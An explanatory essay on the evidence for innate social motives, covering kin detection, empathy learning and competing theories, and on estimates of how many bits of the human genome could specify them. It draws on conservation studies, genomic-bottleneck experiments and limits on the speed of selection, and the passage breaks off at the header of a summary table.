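Some of the best-known evidence for specialised social reasoning comes from a puzzle by Peter Wason. People see four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and choose which cards to turn over to check whether any break the rule. The correct cards are P and not-Q. According to Cosmides and Tooby, only 5% to 30% of people get this right for most rules, even familiar ones, but 65% to 80% succeed when the rule describes an exchange and breaking it means cheating. People do well even when the exchange is strange, such as getting a facial tattoo in return for cassava root. Researchers have found this ability with exchange rules in children aged three to four and among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

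Critics reply that people are good at checking any rule about duties or permissions. People are indeed good at checking safety rules too, such as a rule to wear a mask when working with toxic gas. Cosmides and Tooby answer that brain damage can impair reasoning about cheats without impairing reasoning about safety rules. People also become worse at spotting violations of an exchange rule when the violation is an innocent mistake or brings the violator no benefit, or when the situation makes cheating difficult.

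These results fit a specialised mechanism better than a general skill with rules. But a three-year-old has already experienced plenty of swaps and broken promises, so the mechanism could still be partly learned. The puzzle also tests what people notice, which may differ from what they want.

For motives, Cosmides and Tooby propose that the brain stores a "welfare trade-off ratio" for each familiar person. This is the weight that someone gives to that person's welfare relative to their own. In simplified form, people help when

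weight × benefit to the other person > cost to oneself

Kinship, past cooperation and the other person's strength all affect the weight. On this account, anger is a reaction to being given too little weight, and it pressures the other person to give more. It should therefore be stronger when someone harms us for a small gain than for a large one.

The ratio could fill a gap in Byrnes's theory, which explains little about what makes the brain classify someone as a friend or an enemy. The evidence that the ratio's settings are innate is weaker. In one set of studies, men with greater upper-body strength were more prone to anger and felt entitled to better treatment, and attractive women showed the same pattern. Cosmides and Tooby predicted this because such people have more bargaining power. But people who usually get their way by being angry could simply learn to be angry more often.

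### How people recognise a sibling

Studies of siblings provide a more detailed test because they link specific cues to specific motives. Helping close relatives can spread a person's genes, since relatives are likely to carry copies of them. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant. Evolution could therefore favour both altruism towards siblings and sexual aversion to them, but people cannot perceive genetic relatedness directly.

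Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the brain estimates how closely related a possible sibling is from two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for the other child as a newborn. This is good evidence, but only an older sibling can have it. A younger sibling has to rely on the second cue, the number of years the two lived together during childhood. The brain combines the cues into a "kinship index" for each person, which regulates altruism and sexual aversion separately.

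More than 600 people, mostly young adults, answered questionnaires. To measure altruism, the researchers asked 154 of them how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Other participants rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling of the opposite sex. Another group ranked 19 offences, including consensual sex between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were. The researchers used this ranking as an indirect measure of the participants' own aversion to sibling incest.

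The researchers counted the newborn cue as present if the participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they shared a biological mother. The researchers did not observe the mothers with their newborns.

The correlations below show how closely each measure followed the number of years the siblings had lived together. Zero means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

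| Measure | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had lived with a sibling for longer were more altruistic towards that sibling and more averse to incest, but only when the newborn cue was absent. With the cue, both were high however long the siblings had lived together, and people without it reached the same level only after about 14 to 18 years of living together. The evidence is weakest for moral opposition, which was measured in only 74 people and showed no statistically significant interaction between the two cues. Even the highest correlation, 0.41, means time together accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in altruism.

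The researchers also compared the two cues among older siblings, who could have both. In 128 sibling pairs, the newborn cue had a correlation of 0.32 with altruism, or 0.22 after adjustment for time together. Time together had a correlation of 0.24 with altruism, but only 0.04 after adjustment for the newborn cue. Conscious beliefs mattered less than the cues. Years spent together predicted altruism and aversion even towards siblings whom participants believed to be adopted or step-siblings.

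The findings on altruism have held up well. *Coresidence duration and cues of maternal investment regulate sibling altruism across cultures* combines six studies from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, and the results supported both cues. Seeing one's father care for the newborn had no effect. *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood* found the same pattern in a large population-based sample of Finns, in how often adult siblings were in contact, how close they felt and how much they helped each other.

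The results for incest are less consistent. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total years siblings lived together predicted aversion better than their age when they began living together. But *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) found evidence for an early sensitive period. Among men without the newborn cue, only an age gap of less than about three years predicted stronger aversion to incest with a sister. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, time spent living with a same-sex sibling influenced disgust and moral judgement, but time with an opposite-sex sibling did not show that pattern. This is roughly the reverse of what the kin-detection theory predicts, although the researchers warned that their data were limited.

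Culture may also affect judgements about incest. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that people's choices closely followed the biological costs of inbreeding, but could not determine whether cultural norms played a part.

### A rich adaptation or a cheap rule

The rule that Lieberman and colleagues propose is short:

kinship index = high if the newborn cue is present; otherwise, it rises with years of living together

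Cosmides and Tooby nevertheless regard the system as a rich adaptation, because it has to monitor both cues, combine them and pass the result to two motives. They also argue that a general learner could not discover the cues, because a child would have to know who its relatives are before it could find out which cues predict relatedness.

That argument is sound for the choice of cues, but it does not mean the genome has to describe a mother or a household. By the time a sibling arrives, a child has learned to recognise its mother. An innate circuit might only need to combine that learned recognition with a crude response to newborns. A thought assessor of the kind Byrnes proposes could combine the two.

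Ordinary familiarity could explain some of the results and would require even less genetic information. If people come to care about anyone they grow up with, they will usually care about their siblings. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of families that include step- and half-siblings, concluded that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. A rule based on familiarity would produce this result, and it would rarely have gone wrong in ancestral families. *Family ties* describes a consensus that humans and other primates rely mainly on association to identify their relatives.

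But familiarity alone doesn't explain why the newborn cue makes time together irrelevant. Nor does it explain why the same cues go with more helping and less sexual interest, since familiar people don't become less attractive in general. The genome would have to specify the sexual aversion separately, or culture would have to teach it. The lack of an effect for fathers also suggests a specific trigger, although fathers usually spend less time than mothers with a newborn.

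The response to the newborn cue could still be learned. Parents often tell an older child to be gentle with the baby and ask for help with it, so the child might develop a habit of caring. Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that the real cues could be unidentified ones that correlate very highly with those they measured.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence for a specialised mechanism, but one that takes fairly little genetic information to specify. Cosmides and Tooby themselves call kin detection "a proprietary learning system", meaning one that learns only one kind of thing, and they leave open how much of human learning works this way. If other social adaptations are equally simple, people could have dozens of them without a long genetic description.

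### Empathy as learned matching

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that people learn by association to "catch" other people's feelings, a reaction often regarded as a biological foundation of morality. *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018) distinguishes this automatic process from the controlled processes that interpret other people's feelings. When we catch a feeling, ours matches the other person's, so their distress makes us distressed. Envy and sadism don't involve this matching, and neither does compassion, since we can feel compassion for someone without feeling what they feel.

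*Empathy is not in our genes* identifies three kinds of experience that make this learning possible. Everyday examples show how each could work:

- Self-stimulation: a baby hears its own crying while it feels distressed, so the sound of crying becomes linked to distress.
- Synchronous emotion: a loud bang frightens a baby and its father together, and the baby sees a frightened face while feeling afraid.
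- Affect mirroring: a mother copies her baby's smile, so the baby sees a smile while feeling happy.

Later, the cry or the face alone brings on the feeling. This requires no innate circuit for recognizing frightened faces. Byrnes's account of empathy also relies on learned predictions, but he adds innate signals that mark a feeling as somebody else's.

Heyes draws on research with animals, infants, adults and robots. Her work on copying supports the view that much less is innate. If newborns could copy facial expressions, they would need some innate link between another person's face and their own. But *Imitation* (Heyes, 2016) discusses a longitudinal study that found no evidence that newborns can copy facial gestures, hand movements or vocal sounds. Heyes also infers that new experiences can strengthen empathy and that social change can break it.

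If Heyes is right, the genome does not have to specify emotional matching. But wanting to relieve someone's distress is different from matching it, and could still be innate. Her theory also assumes that babies can feel distress and pleasure, and that they spend a lot of time with people who respond to them. It removes one thing the genome might have to specify, but does not show that there are few others.

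### Learning to value someone else's happiness

A team led by Yi Zhang at the University of Southern California (USC) tested whether people can learn to value another person's welfare. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports the team's four online experiments with 1,500 US adults. According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, USC's own account of the study, participants watched a cartoon character have good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number showed how much the participant had gained or lost. Some participants gained when the character was happy, while others gained when it was unhappy.

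The participants then saw the character in new scenes, without any payments. Those who had profited from the character's happiness reported more empathy. They also worked harder to earn rewards while viewing the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and sometimes lost points if they chose a card that the character liked. Those who had learned to link the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

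The effect carried over to new scenes, so participants had probably come to value the character's happiness itself and not just one particular picture. This is the kind of learning the grounding problem requires, because a reward became attached to a concept that no genome could have located in advance. The result supports Heyes's general approach, but it fits the theories of Byrnes and Turner equally well.

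The experiments provide less evidence about where caring first comes from, because the participants were adults who already understood happiness and had cared about other people for years. The comparison between the two groups also does not show whether one group became warmer towards the character or the other became colder.

Even so, ordinary life contains many similar pairings. The USC researchers suggest that empathy grows in families, classrooms and teams because one person's success often benefits everyone. People could also learn what to value by watching others. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that people acquire incentives by experiencing rewards, by observing others experience them, and by adopting other people's goals. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, apply a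 similar idea to empathy.

### Curiosity, options and altruism

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks that the main human drives are curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment is the drive to keep one's options open, and researchers can measure it in bits. In a fully predictable world, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations an agent can bring about, so someone who can reach 1,024 situations has 10 bits of empowerment. Death leaves only one outcome, which is zero bits. Cannell therefore thinks that people can learn to avoid death without an innate fear of it, as soon as they understand what it is.

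Cannell explains several social motives in the same way. A general drive for empowerment would lead people to want money and status, because both give them more options. He does accept that some emotional circuits are innate. He derives guilt, affection and generosity from altruism or empathy. He thinks fairness and revenge come from anger combined with an understanding of other minds, and he treats revenge as planning done by someone who is angry.

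Byrnes objected that people seek revenge because they crave it, sometimes giving up everything else they want to get it. Cannell replied that anger and planning are both innate and together produce revenge. This answers much of the objection, but it works less well for fairness. Anger can explain why a child protests at getting fewer sweets than another child, but not why a child would protest at getting more.

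Byrnes also pointed out that curiosity needs something to direct it. A curious agent could spend its life studying the shapes of pebbles, or running a simple program that never stops producing new patterns. He thinks innate detectors for faces and speech direct human curiosity towards people. Cannell doubts these detectors still matter much in humans and thinks they mattered more in ancestors with smaller brains.

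Altruism is the largest gap in Cannell's account. He agrees that it has an innate component, which depends on a learned understanding of other people's minds, and he expects it to be more fragile than curiosity and harder to scale correctly. But naming the drive does not explain how an innate circuit could recognise what is good for somebody else. So a theory with only two or three drives may still be complicated to describe if one of them is altruism.

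### Values learned through language

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture the largest role. In his account, innate rewards are strong when people need food, water or shelter. Once people have these, innate rewards become rare, and they decide what to do by falling back on what their culture has taught them people should do.

Millidge thinks the cortex learns values much as a language model learns from text. People talk about honesty and loyalty constantly, so a brain that learns to predict speech and behaviour will form concepts of them. The reward system comes to treat some of these concepts as good, partly because speakers connect them with words like "right". The good feeling then spreads to associated concepts. For example, people who favour one policy may come to favour another that they often hear mentioned with it, even if the two have no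 logical connection. The cortex also influences the rewards that train it, which helps explain why a photograph of a snake need not frighten someone who would fear a real one.

This explains why people hold contradictory values, and why a conversation or a new community can change them. Millidge calls the proposal speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. The proposal is also mainly about considered values, whereas Byrnes is trying to explain the desires those values might develop from.

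Millidge seems to assume some of what the account needs to explain. Millidge says people receive a lot of positive reinforcement for showing the right values, but approval can only reinforce behaviour if the person already finds approval rewarding. A child might learn to like approval because it comes with food and comfort, which the USC experiment suggests is possible. Otherwise, the genome must supply some reward for approval. Millidge also assumes humans are intrinsically interested in morality. Language cannot explain social motives in animals, or any that babies have before they understand speech.

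### What the dispute is about

Everyone in this debate accepts that some rewards are innate and that a great deal is learned. They disagree about how many social rewards are innate, how specific their triggers are, and how much a normal upbringing has to add.

It is hard to say how many innate components human social motives require. Cosmides and Tooby expect at least one specialised component for every kind of problem that needs its own standard of success, and they list well over a dozen. Cannell thinks altruism and anger may be enough when combined with general drives. Byrnes doubts that one simple theory will cover all the social emotions, because he thinks eye contact and disgust each have dedicated circuits. But he told Cannell that the two or three most important circuits might produce most of what we recognise as human social behaviour, with hundreds of others adding only details.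 The number therefore depends partly on how closely a theory has to match real people.

The views differ more clearly on triggers. For Cosmides and Tooby, a trigger can be as specific as one's own mother caring for a newborn, or a person who deliberately takes a benefit without paying for it. Byrnes relies on simpler cues, such as faces, voices and eye contact, and attributes the rest to learning. Heyes thinks that even the link between a frightened face and the feeling of fear is learned. Cosmides and Tooby describe a useful way to separate the effects of training from those of inheritance. In one experiment, people noticed changes to animals in photographs faster and more accurately than changes to vehicles, although modern adults have far more reason to watch traffic. Testing a social trigger that mattered to our ancestors but gets little training today would help separate the two in the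 same way.

Cosmides and Tooby think upbringing mostly supplies information, such as how long a child has lived with a sibling, to mechanisms that already have a purpose. In Heyes's theory, upbringing builds the matching mechanism, and in Millidge's, it supplies most of people's values. Miller suspects that innate rewards are hard to change, because otherwise other people would change them for their own benefit. Millidge thinks propaganda does something close to this. Both could be right if propaganda changes what people value on reflection without changing their basic rewards.

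Several observations could count against each view:

- Many adaptations: children adopted as newborns would be an especially good test of kin detection. Their older siblings see the mother care for them but know that they are not biologically related. If these older siblings showed no more altruism than other children who had lived with an adopted sibling for the same time, the newborn cue would look like a product of belief. More generally, the view would suffer if kinship, fairness and alliance all turned out to depend on the same few circuits.
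- Little that is specifically social: Heyes's theory would be in trouble if babies caught other people's emotions before they had any chance to learn the match, or did so equally well when their carers rarely mirrored them. Concern for others that appeared before language, without any history of shared rewards, would count against Millidge. Dolan (2026), in *Toddlers are happier giving treats to others than receiving them, study finds*, reports a result in this direction, but toddlers have already had many chances to learn that giving pleases people.
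- A short list of rewards that train a general learner: the view would be wrong if innate circuits responded to abstract social concepts that no simpler cue could have taught them to recognise. It would also fail if researchers traced the supposed innate face and voice detectors and found that they had no influence on social reward.

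## Estimates of how many bits the genome could spend on social motives

Even with a complete list of innate social motives, we would not know how much genetic information they need. One way to estimate it is to start with the whole genome and subtract the DNA that could not contribute. A second is to count only the DNA that changed after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. A third is to guess how long the brain's reward rules would be if a programmer wrote them out. The estimates range from kilobytes to megabytes, partly because the methods measure different things.

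### From the whole genome to the letters that matter

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each can be one of four kinds, so two bits are enough to identify a letter. A byte is 8 bits, which gives:

3.1 billion letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes

The often quoted figure of 3 gigabytes comes from storing each letter as a character of text, which takes a whole byte.

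The genome's capacity is 775 megabytes, but much of the sequence could change without affecting anyone's survival or number of children. Natural selection tends to remove harmful changes, and geneticists can look for signs of that removal.

One sign that a DNA letter has a function is that it has stayed the same in many species. The estimated share of such letters depends on which species researchers compare and how strict a test they use. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, which compares 240 mammals, estimates that about 13% of the human genome is under some constraint, but only 3.53% passed the stricter test that its researchers used to study disease. With a looser test, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found constraint at 7.1% of letters across mammals and 3.1% across primates.

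Species comparisons can overlook DNA that matters only in humans and their close relatives. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at genetic differences among living people. Harmful variants usually stay rare, so an excess of rare variants in one type of DNA suggests that selection is acting on it. Excluding protein-coding DNA, they estimated that changes at about 9% of the genome would be harmful, or 7.7% after correcting for a likely bias in the method. Around four fifths of these changes would do only slight harm. The 5% of DNA most conserved across primates contained 17% of the harmful changes, which suggests that species comparisons miss most of them.

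Protein-coding letters add less than one percentage point to this estimate, so a reasonable share is 7% to 10% of the genome, or 54 to 78 megabytes.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, get 49 megabytes from a similar calculation, enough for the text of about 80 English books. But they consider the method unreliable, because selection can preserve a letter that got there by chance. They illustrate this with an extreme version of a standard model of evolution, in which the effect of every letter depends on all the others. A genome of 5 million letters starts out random and acquires about 17 helpful mutations, after which any single change makes it worse. Selection now protects all 5 million letters, so the usual method gives 10 million bits, although nearly all of the sequence is still random. Real genomes are unlikely to be so interdependent,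 but the model shows that the number of protected letters can far exceed the number of bits an organism's design requires.

The count of 2 bits per letter can also be too high or too low, according to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022). Different sequences can often do the same job, so a letter under selection usually holds less than 2 bits. But very weak selection can spread information over many letters without leaving a detectable sign at any of them. In one simulation, 1,000 places in the genome each held less than a tenth of a bit but together held 88 bits of information about a trait.

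Estimating how much of the genome's information specifies the brain, rather than the rest of the body, is mostly guesswork. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* explains why it is so hard to sort DNA by organ. Genes make up barely 2% of the genome. Hundreds of thousands of other stretches, perhaps millions, are enhancers, which help switch genes on in particular cells at particular times. One enhancer may influence several genes and one gene may respond to many enhancers, so the same piece of DNA may help build both the hypothalamus and the gut. Biologists also still do not know where all the enhancers are.

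If between a tenth and a half of the DNA under selection matters to the brain's design, that DNA holds roughly 5 to 39 megabytes. Social motives must account for much less, since the same DNA also has to provide for vision, movement, memory, hunger and the basic workings of neurons. A share of 1% to 10% would be between 54 kilobytes and 4 megabytes. These shares are guesses, and they affect the result far more than whether 7% or 10% of the genome is under selection.

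### How a small genome can wire a large brain

Even the full 775 megabytes would be far too little to list the brain's connections. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that the wiring diagram must therefore be compressed to pass through a "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, gives the figures.

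The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Recording which neurons connect to which takes about 90,000 bits (302²), and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human cortex has around 10 billion neurons. Listing their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times what the human genome can hold.

This rules out a genome that lists individual connections, but nobody in the debate over social motives proposes one. It does not show that most behaviour is learned. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. In his view, the genome holds rules for wiring, and a short rule can produce a lot of structure. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

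Simple grids do not recognise faces or build webs, so Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short rules can also produce networks that perform useful tasks. They used a large artificial neural network to perform a task, with its connection strengths determining how well it did so. A smaller network served as the genome, taking the labels of two neurons in the larger network and calculating how strongly they should connect. Each label was a string of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark a neuron's surface.

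The researchers trained the larger network on its task, then trained the smaller one to reproduce the resulting connections. They used the smaller network's output as the larger network's starting point for the next round. In the tests with images, they repeated this 500 times. Finally, they set the larger network's connections using the smaller one and measured how well the larger network performed before any further training. The compression ratio is the number of adjustable values in the larger network divided by the number in the smaller one.

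| Task | Values in the larger network | Compression | Result before further training | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
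| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% correct | 89% correct |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Almost the trained score | Trained score |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | Trained score |

Guessing is right 10% of the time in the image tasks. The digit network did no better than that when the researchers kept its connection strengths but shuffled them among the neurons, so the smaller network had captured a particular pattern of wiring. In BeamRider, the starting score remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

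Compression sometimes helped with new problems. Networks trained on the cheetah task without compression often found odd ways to move, such as sliding along on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but then adapted faster than the uncompressed ones. What the smaller network had stored from the photographs helped the larger one learn to read house numbers as much as the uncompressed connections did. But after compression, the digit network learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network that started with random connections.

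These results show that a short set of wiring rules can give a network considerable ability before it has any experience. The compression ratios range from about 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the task and the acceptable loss, so they do not establish a ratio for the brain. The training method also differs from evolution because it passes what a network learns directly to the next generation's genome, so the experiments do not show that natural selection would find such rules.

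A more important limit for social motives is that each pixel of an image always arrives at the same input neuron, so the smaller network can identify that neuron by its label. The experiments are therefore good support for a crude innate face detector, which also gets its input from cells in predictable places. But compression does not solve the grounding problem, so the genome still needs a learned link like the one Byrnes proposes.

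Compression could let the genome repeat such links with little extra information. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a network from copies of one module and added a copy each time the task required a longer memory. The number of values to learn grew with every copy when they trained the connections between modules directly, but stayed almost constant when a small generator network produced those connections. This fits the idea that once the genome has the rules for one of Byrnes's thought assessors, it would need little more information to specify others.

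### What could be new in humans

Comparing the human genome with the chimpanzee genome can narrow the estimate by excluding what they share. Geneticists who compared the two in 2005 found about 35 million single-letter differences, a little over 1% of the letters they could line up. Roughly half of these changes arose on the human side. At 2 bits each, the human changes come to about 4.4 megabytes, and most probably have no effect. If 7% to 10% of them fell in DNA under selection, those would total 300 to 440 kilobytes. The true figure for single-letter changes is probably lower, because selection removes many changes in that DNA.

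This count leaves out DNA that the older methods could not read. In 2025, *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* presented complete sequences for other apes, including some of the fastest-changing regions, which contain gene families found only in certain lineages. A letter that differs between one person and one chimpanzee may also vary among people. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* aligned eight complete human genomes with twelve from other apes to separate differences between species from variation among people. Better sequences make the list of changes more accurate, but they do not show which changes affect the brain, let alone a social motive.

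A limit on the speed of natural selection would provide an independent check. Robert Worden, now at University College London, proposed one in 1995 and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He measures information by how much selection narrows the range of traits in a population. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. When each pair of parents has *N* offspring on average, he calculates that the long-term gain is at most about

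log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation

With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit, because a stable population keeps only two of the four, and choosing half of the possibilities is worth one bit. The immune system, the skeleton, the brain and everything else that selection improves have to share this bit.

If the human and chimpanzee lines separated 6.5 million years ago and a generation takes 25 years, there have been 260,000 generations since. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 260,000 bits, or about 33 kilobytes, for everything new in humans. If a tenth of that went to the brain, the brain's share would be just over 3 kilobytes.

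The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999. In his model, each of a genome's *G* bits is either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the less fit half dies. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one good bit per generation. Sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes, so the number of good bits varies among the children by roughly √*G*, and removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount. Worden takes *G* to be about 100 million for humans, which would allow up to 10,000 bits per generation.

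Worden objects that the benefits of good genes do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme doesn't work, however good the others are. His example is a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolved in ten stages, each stage would need about 130 generations to spread through half of the population. The whole organ would take about 1,300 generations, a rate of only 0.03 bits per generation.

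The objection to MacKay's model is partly right, since organs do depend on parts that fit together. But many genetic variants have small effects, and the combined effect of such variants is roughly the sum of their individual effects, even when the underlying rule multiplies them. The sense organ example also considers only one trait, whereas sexual reproduction lets selection spread many variants at once. However, MacKay's rate could not last, because at 10,000 bits per generation, selection would have set all 100 million bits correctly after 10,000 generations.

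Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, and *C* is the average cost of selection, a measure in bits of how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The limit can be *N* times higher than the older ones, but only when selection on each place in the genome is weak. When selection is strong, much of *C* goes into making a variant spread faster rather than making it more likely to take over the population. Worden's calculation left out chance, and Hledík and colleagues say this is why its limit was so strict.

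For example, they use a population of 10,000, a *k* of 2 and a cost of 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would amount to 10% of the genome's capacity. They think this is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Over 260,000 generations, the same rate would give 19.5 megabytes, several times more than all the single-letter changes on the human side could hold, so selection has probably worked well below this limit.

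The limit on how much genetic information humans could have gained therefore ranges from 33 kilobytes to several megabytes, depending on the theory. The 33-kilobyte figure relies on an assumption that later work has undermined.

A similar mistake affected a well-known estimate for the genome as a whole. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that selection can keep only about 100 million letters free of harmful copying errors. At 2 bits per letter, everything meaningful in the human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes. But when he simulated a sexually reproducing population, the result did not match his calculation, and he added a note advising readers not to cite it. The estimates of DNA under selection also contradict his limit, since 7% of the genome is more than 200 million letters.

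These limits on recent change don't cover motives that humans inherited from earlier mammals. Mothers cared for their young long before humans and chimpanzees separated, so the genes behind that care already existed. If a human motive reuses old circuits, the human addition could be tiny even though the whole motive required a lot of information. Worden's calculation allows much more information for this older part. Animal brains have evolved for about 100 million generations, and at a tenth of a bit per generation their design could contain up to 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). This figure depends on the same disputed limit.

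For reward design, the number of bits needed to specify the whole motive is more relevant than the number added during human evolution. Evolution could modify a brain that already had circuits for bonding and distress, but an engineer's learning system has no such circuits unless someone builds them.

### Writing the rewards as code

A programmer might ignore DNA altogether and ask how long the rules would be. Byrnes guesses, with little confidence, that a few thousand lines of pseudocode could describe what the hypothalamus does. Pseudocode is an informal mixture of English and programming notation. If a line has about 40 characters and each character takes one byte, 3,000 lines come to

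3,000 × 40 = 120,000 bytes, or 120 kilobytes

Ordinary compression software typically reduces program text to about a quarter of its size, so the rules might fit into 30 kilobytes. Much of the hypothalamus deals with hunger, temperature, hormones and sleep, but if a third of the code concerned other people, social motives would take up about 10 kilobytes.

This conversion leaves out most of the difficulty. A line such as "if a friend is in pain, reduce reward" has 37 characters, but it works only if something else can detect friends and pain. In Byrnes's account, that requires innate detectors in the brainstem and trained thought assessors, and the guess for the hypothalamus includes neither. Pseudocode also tends to omit the exact strength of each reaction and how the rules change with age.

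Experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues give a rough idea of how much information a detector might add. Their generator for the digit task had 1,973 adjustable values, which take up about 8 kilobytes in a common format of 4 bytes each. The generator for the photograph task had 14,958 values, or 60 kilobytes, and the resulting network was right only 76% of the time. A crude face detector may be closer in size to the digit generator, since it only has to respond to a rough pattern. Six detectors of that size would take 48 kilobytes, far more than the 10 kilobytes of rules that use them. Real detectors could need less information if they share parts, or more if they have to work in poor light and from any angle.

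The length of a description in code is also a poor guide to how much DNA a cell uses to implement it. Worden considers the genome a very inefficient way to encode form and behaviour, and thinks the number of letters has no simple relationship to the information in an organism's traits. A rule that takes one line of code may require a class of neurons with its own receptors, and the growth of those neurons may depend on thousands of letters of regulatory DNA. The code estimate is therefore best read as a low figure for the length of the description, and the estimate from DNA under selection as a high figure for the amount of genome involved.

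### Whether a motive has its own share of the genome

In August 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used similar arithmetic to argue that the brain's design is simple enough for engineers to work out. He began with about 800 megabytes for the genome, removed repetition to get 50 megabytes, and assigned half of that to the brain. He said those 25 megabytes were equivalent to a million lines of code. The biologist P. Z. Myers replied that the genome is not a program for the brain, and that a brain develops through countless interactions among proteins, cells and surroundings, which nobody can work out from the sequence. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and had used it only to set an upper limit on the information in the brain's design before the brain interacts with the world.

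The two were largely arguing about different things. The size of the genome does limit how much information it can contribute to the brain, although the estimate that half of it goes to the brain was a guess. But Myers was right that a short description can be very hard to understand. For example, a few lines of code can define a process whose results nobody can predict without running it.

A small genome can also produce a complex brain, because a short program can build something large. But a genome of *n* bits can take at most 2ⁿ different forms, so under the same conditions it can lead to at most 2ⁿ different brains. Even 10 kilobytes would be enough to specify any one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets of social circuits, but not nearly all of the conceivable wirings of a cortex, since those follow no short rule.

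A second objection is that DNA does not act alone. Cells also inherit proteins and chemical marks on their DNA, and Quanta Magazine describes how DNA folding and signals from other cells affect which genes are active. The geneticist Barbara McClintock called the genome "a highly sensitive organ of the cell" in her Nobel lecture. The writer and biologist Adrian Woolfson argues that diet, microbes, surroundings and culture hold information just as important as the genome's.

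This is a good reason not to treat 775 megabytes as the total information in a person. It is a weaker objection to an estimate of what the genome adds, because conditional description length is calculated with the cell and a normal upbringing already given. The egg's contents could reduce the number of bits the genome must supply, just as the faces around a baby do. But an engineer who copied only the genome's contribution would have to provide substitutes for the egg, the body and the family.

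Developmental systems theorists object to the question itself. They hold that genes, cells and environments produce every trait together, so it makes no sense to say how much of a trait comes from each. The philosopher Susan Oyama, who helped found this school, argued that developmental information arises during development rather than existing in the genes beforehand. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how many bits of DNA specify compassion.

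They are right that the genome has no separate file for each motive. If the same circuit produces compassion, spite and the wish to be admired, as Byrnes proposes, there is no correct way to divide its cost among the three. But one can still ask how many extra bits a brain needs to have a motive, given everything else that is already there. For two motives *M*₁ and *M*₂ and a brain *B*, apart from small corrections:

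K(*M*₁, *M*₂ | *B*) ≤ K(*M*₁ | *B*) + K(*M*₂ | *B*)

Two motives that share a circuit can require much less genetic information together than the sum of what each would require alone. For example, if the shared circuit takes 20 kilobytes and each motive needs another 1 kilobyte, either motive alone requires 21 kilobytes, but both together require 22. Whichever motive is counted second therefore appears to need only 1 kilobyte. This means that individual motives have no fixed size in the genome, but it is still possible to estimate the size of the whole set.

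### A range for the whole set

The estimates differ mainly in how much guesswork they involve:

| Estimate | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
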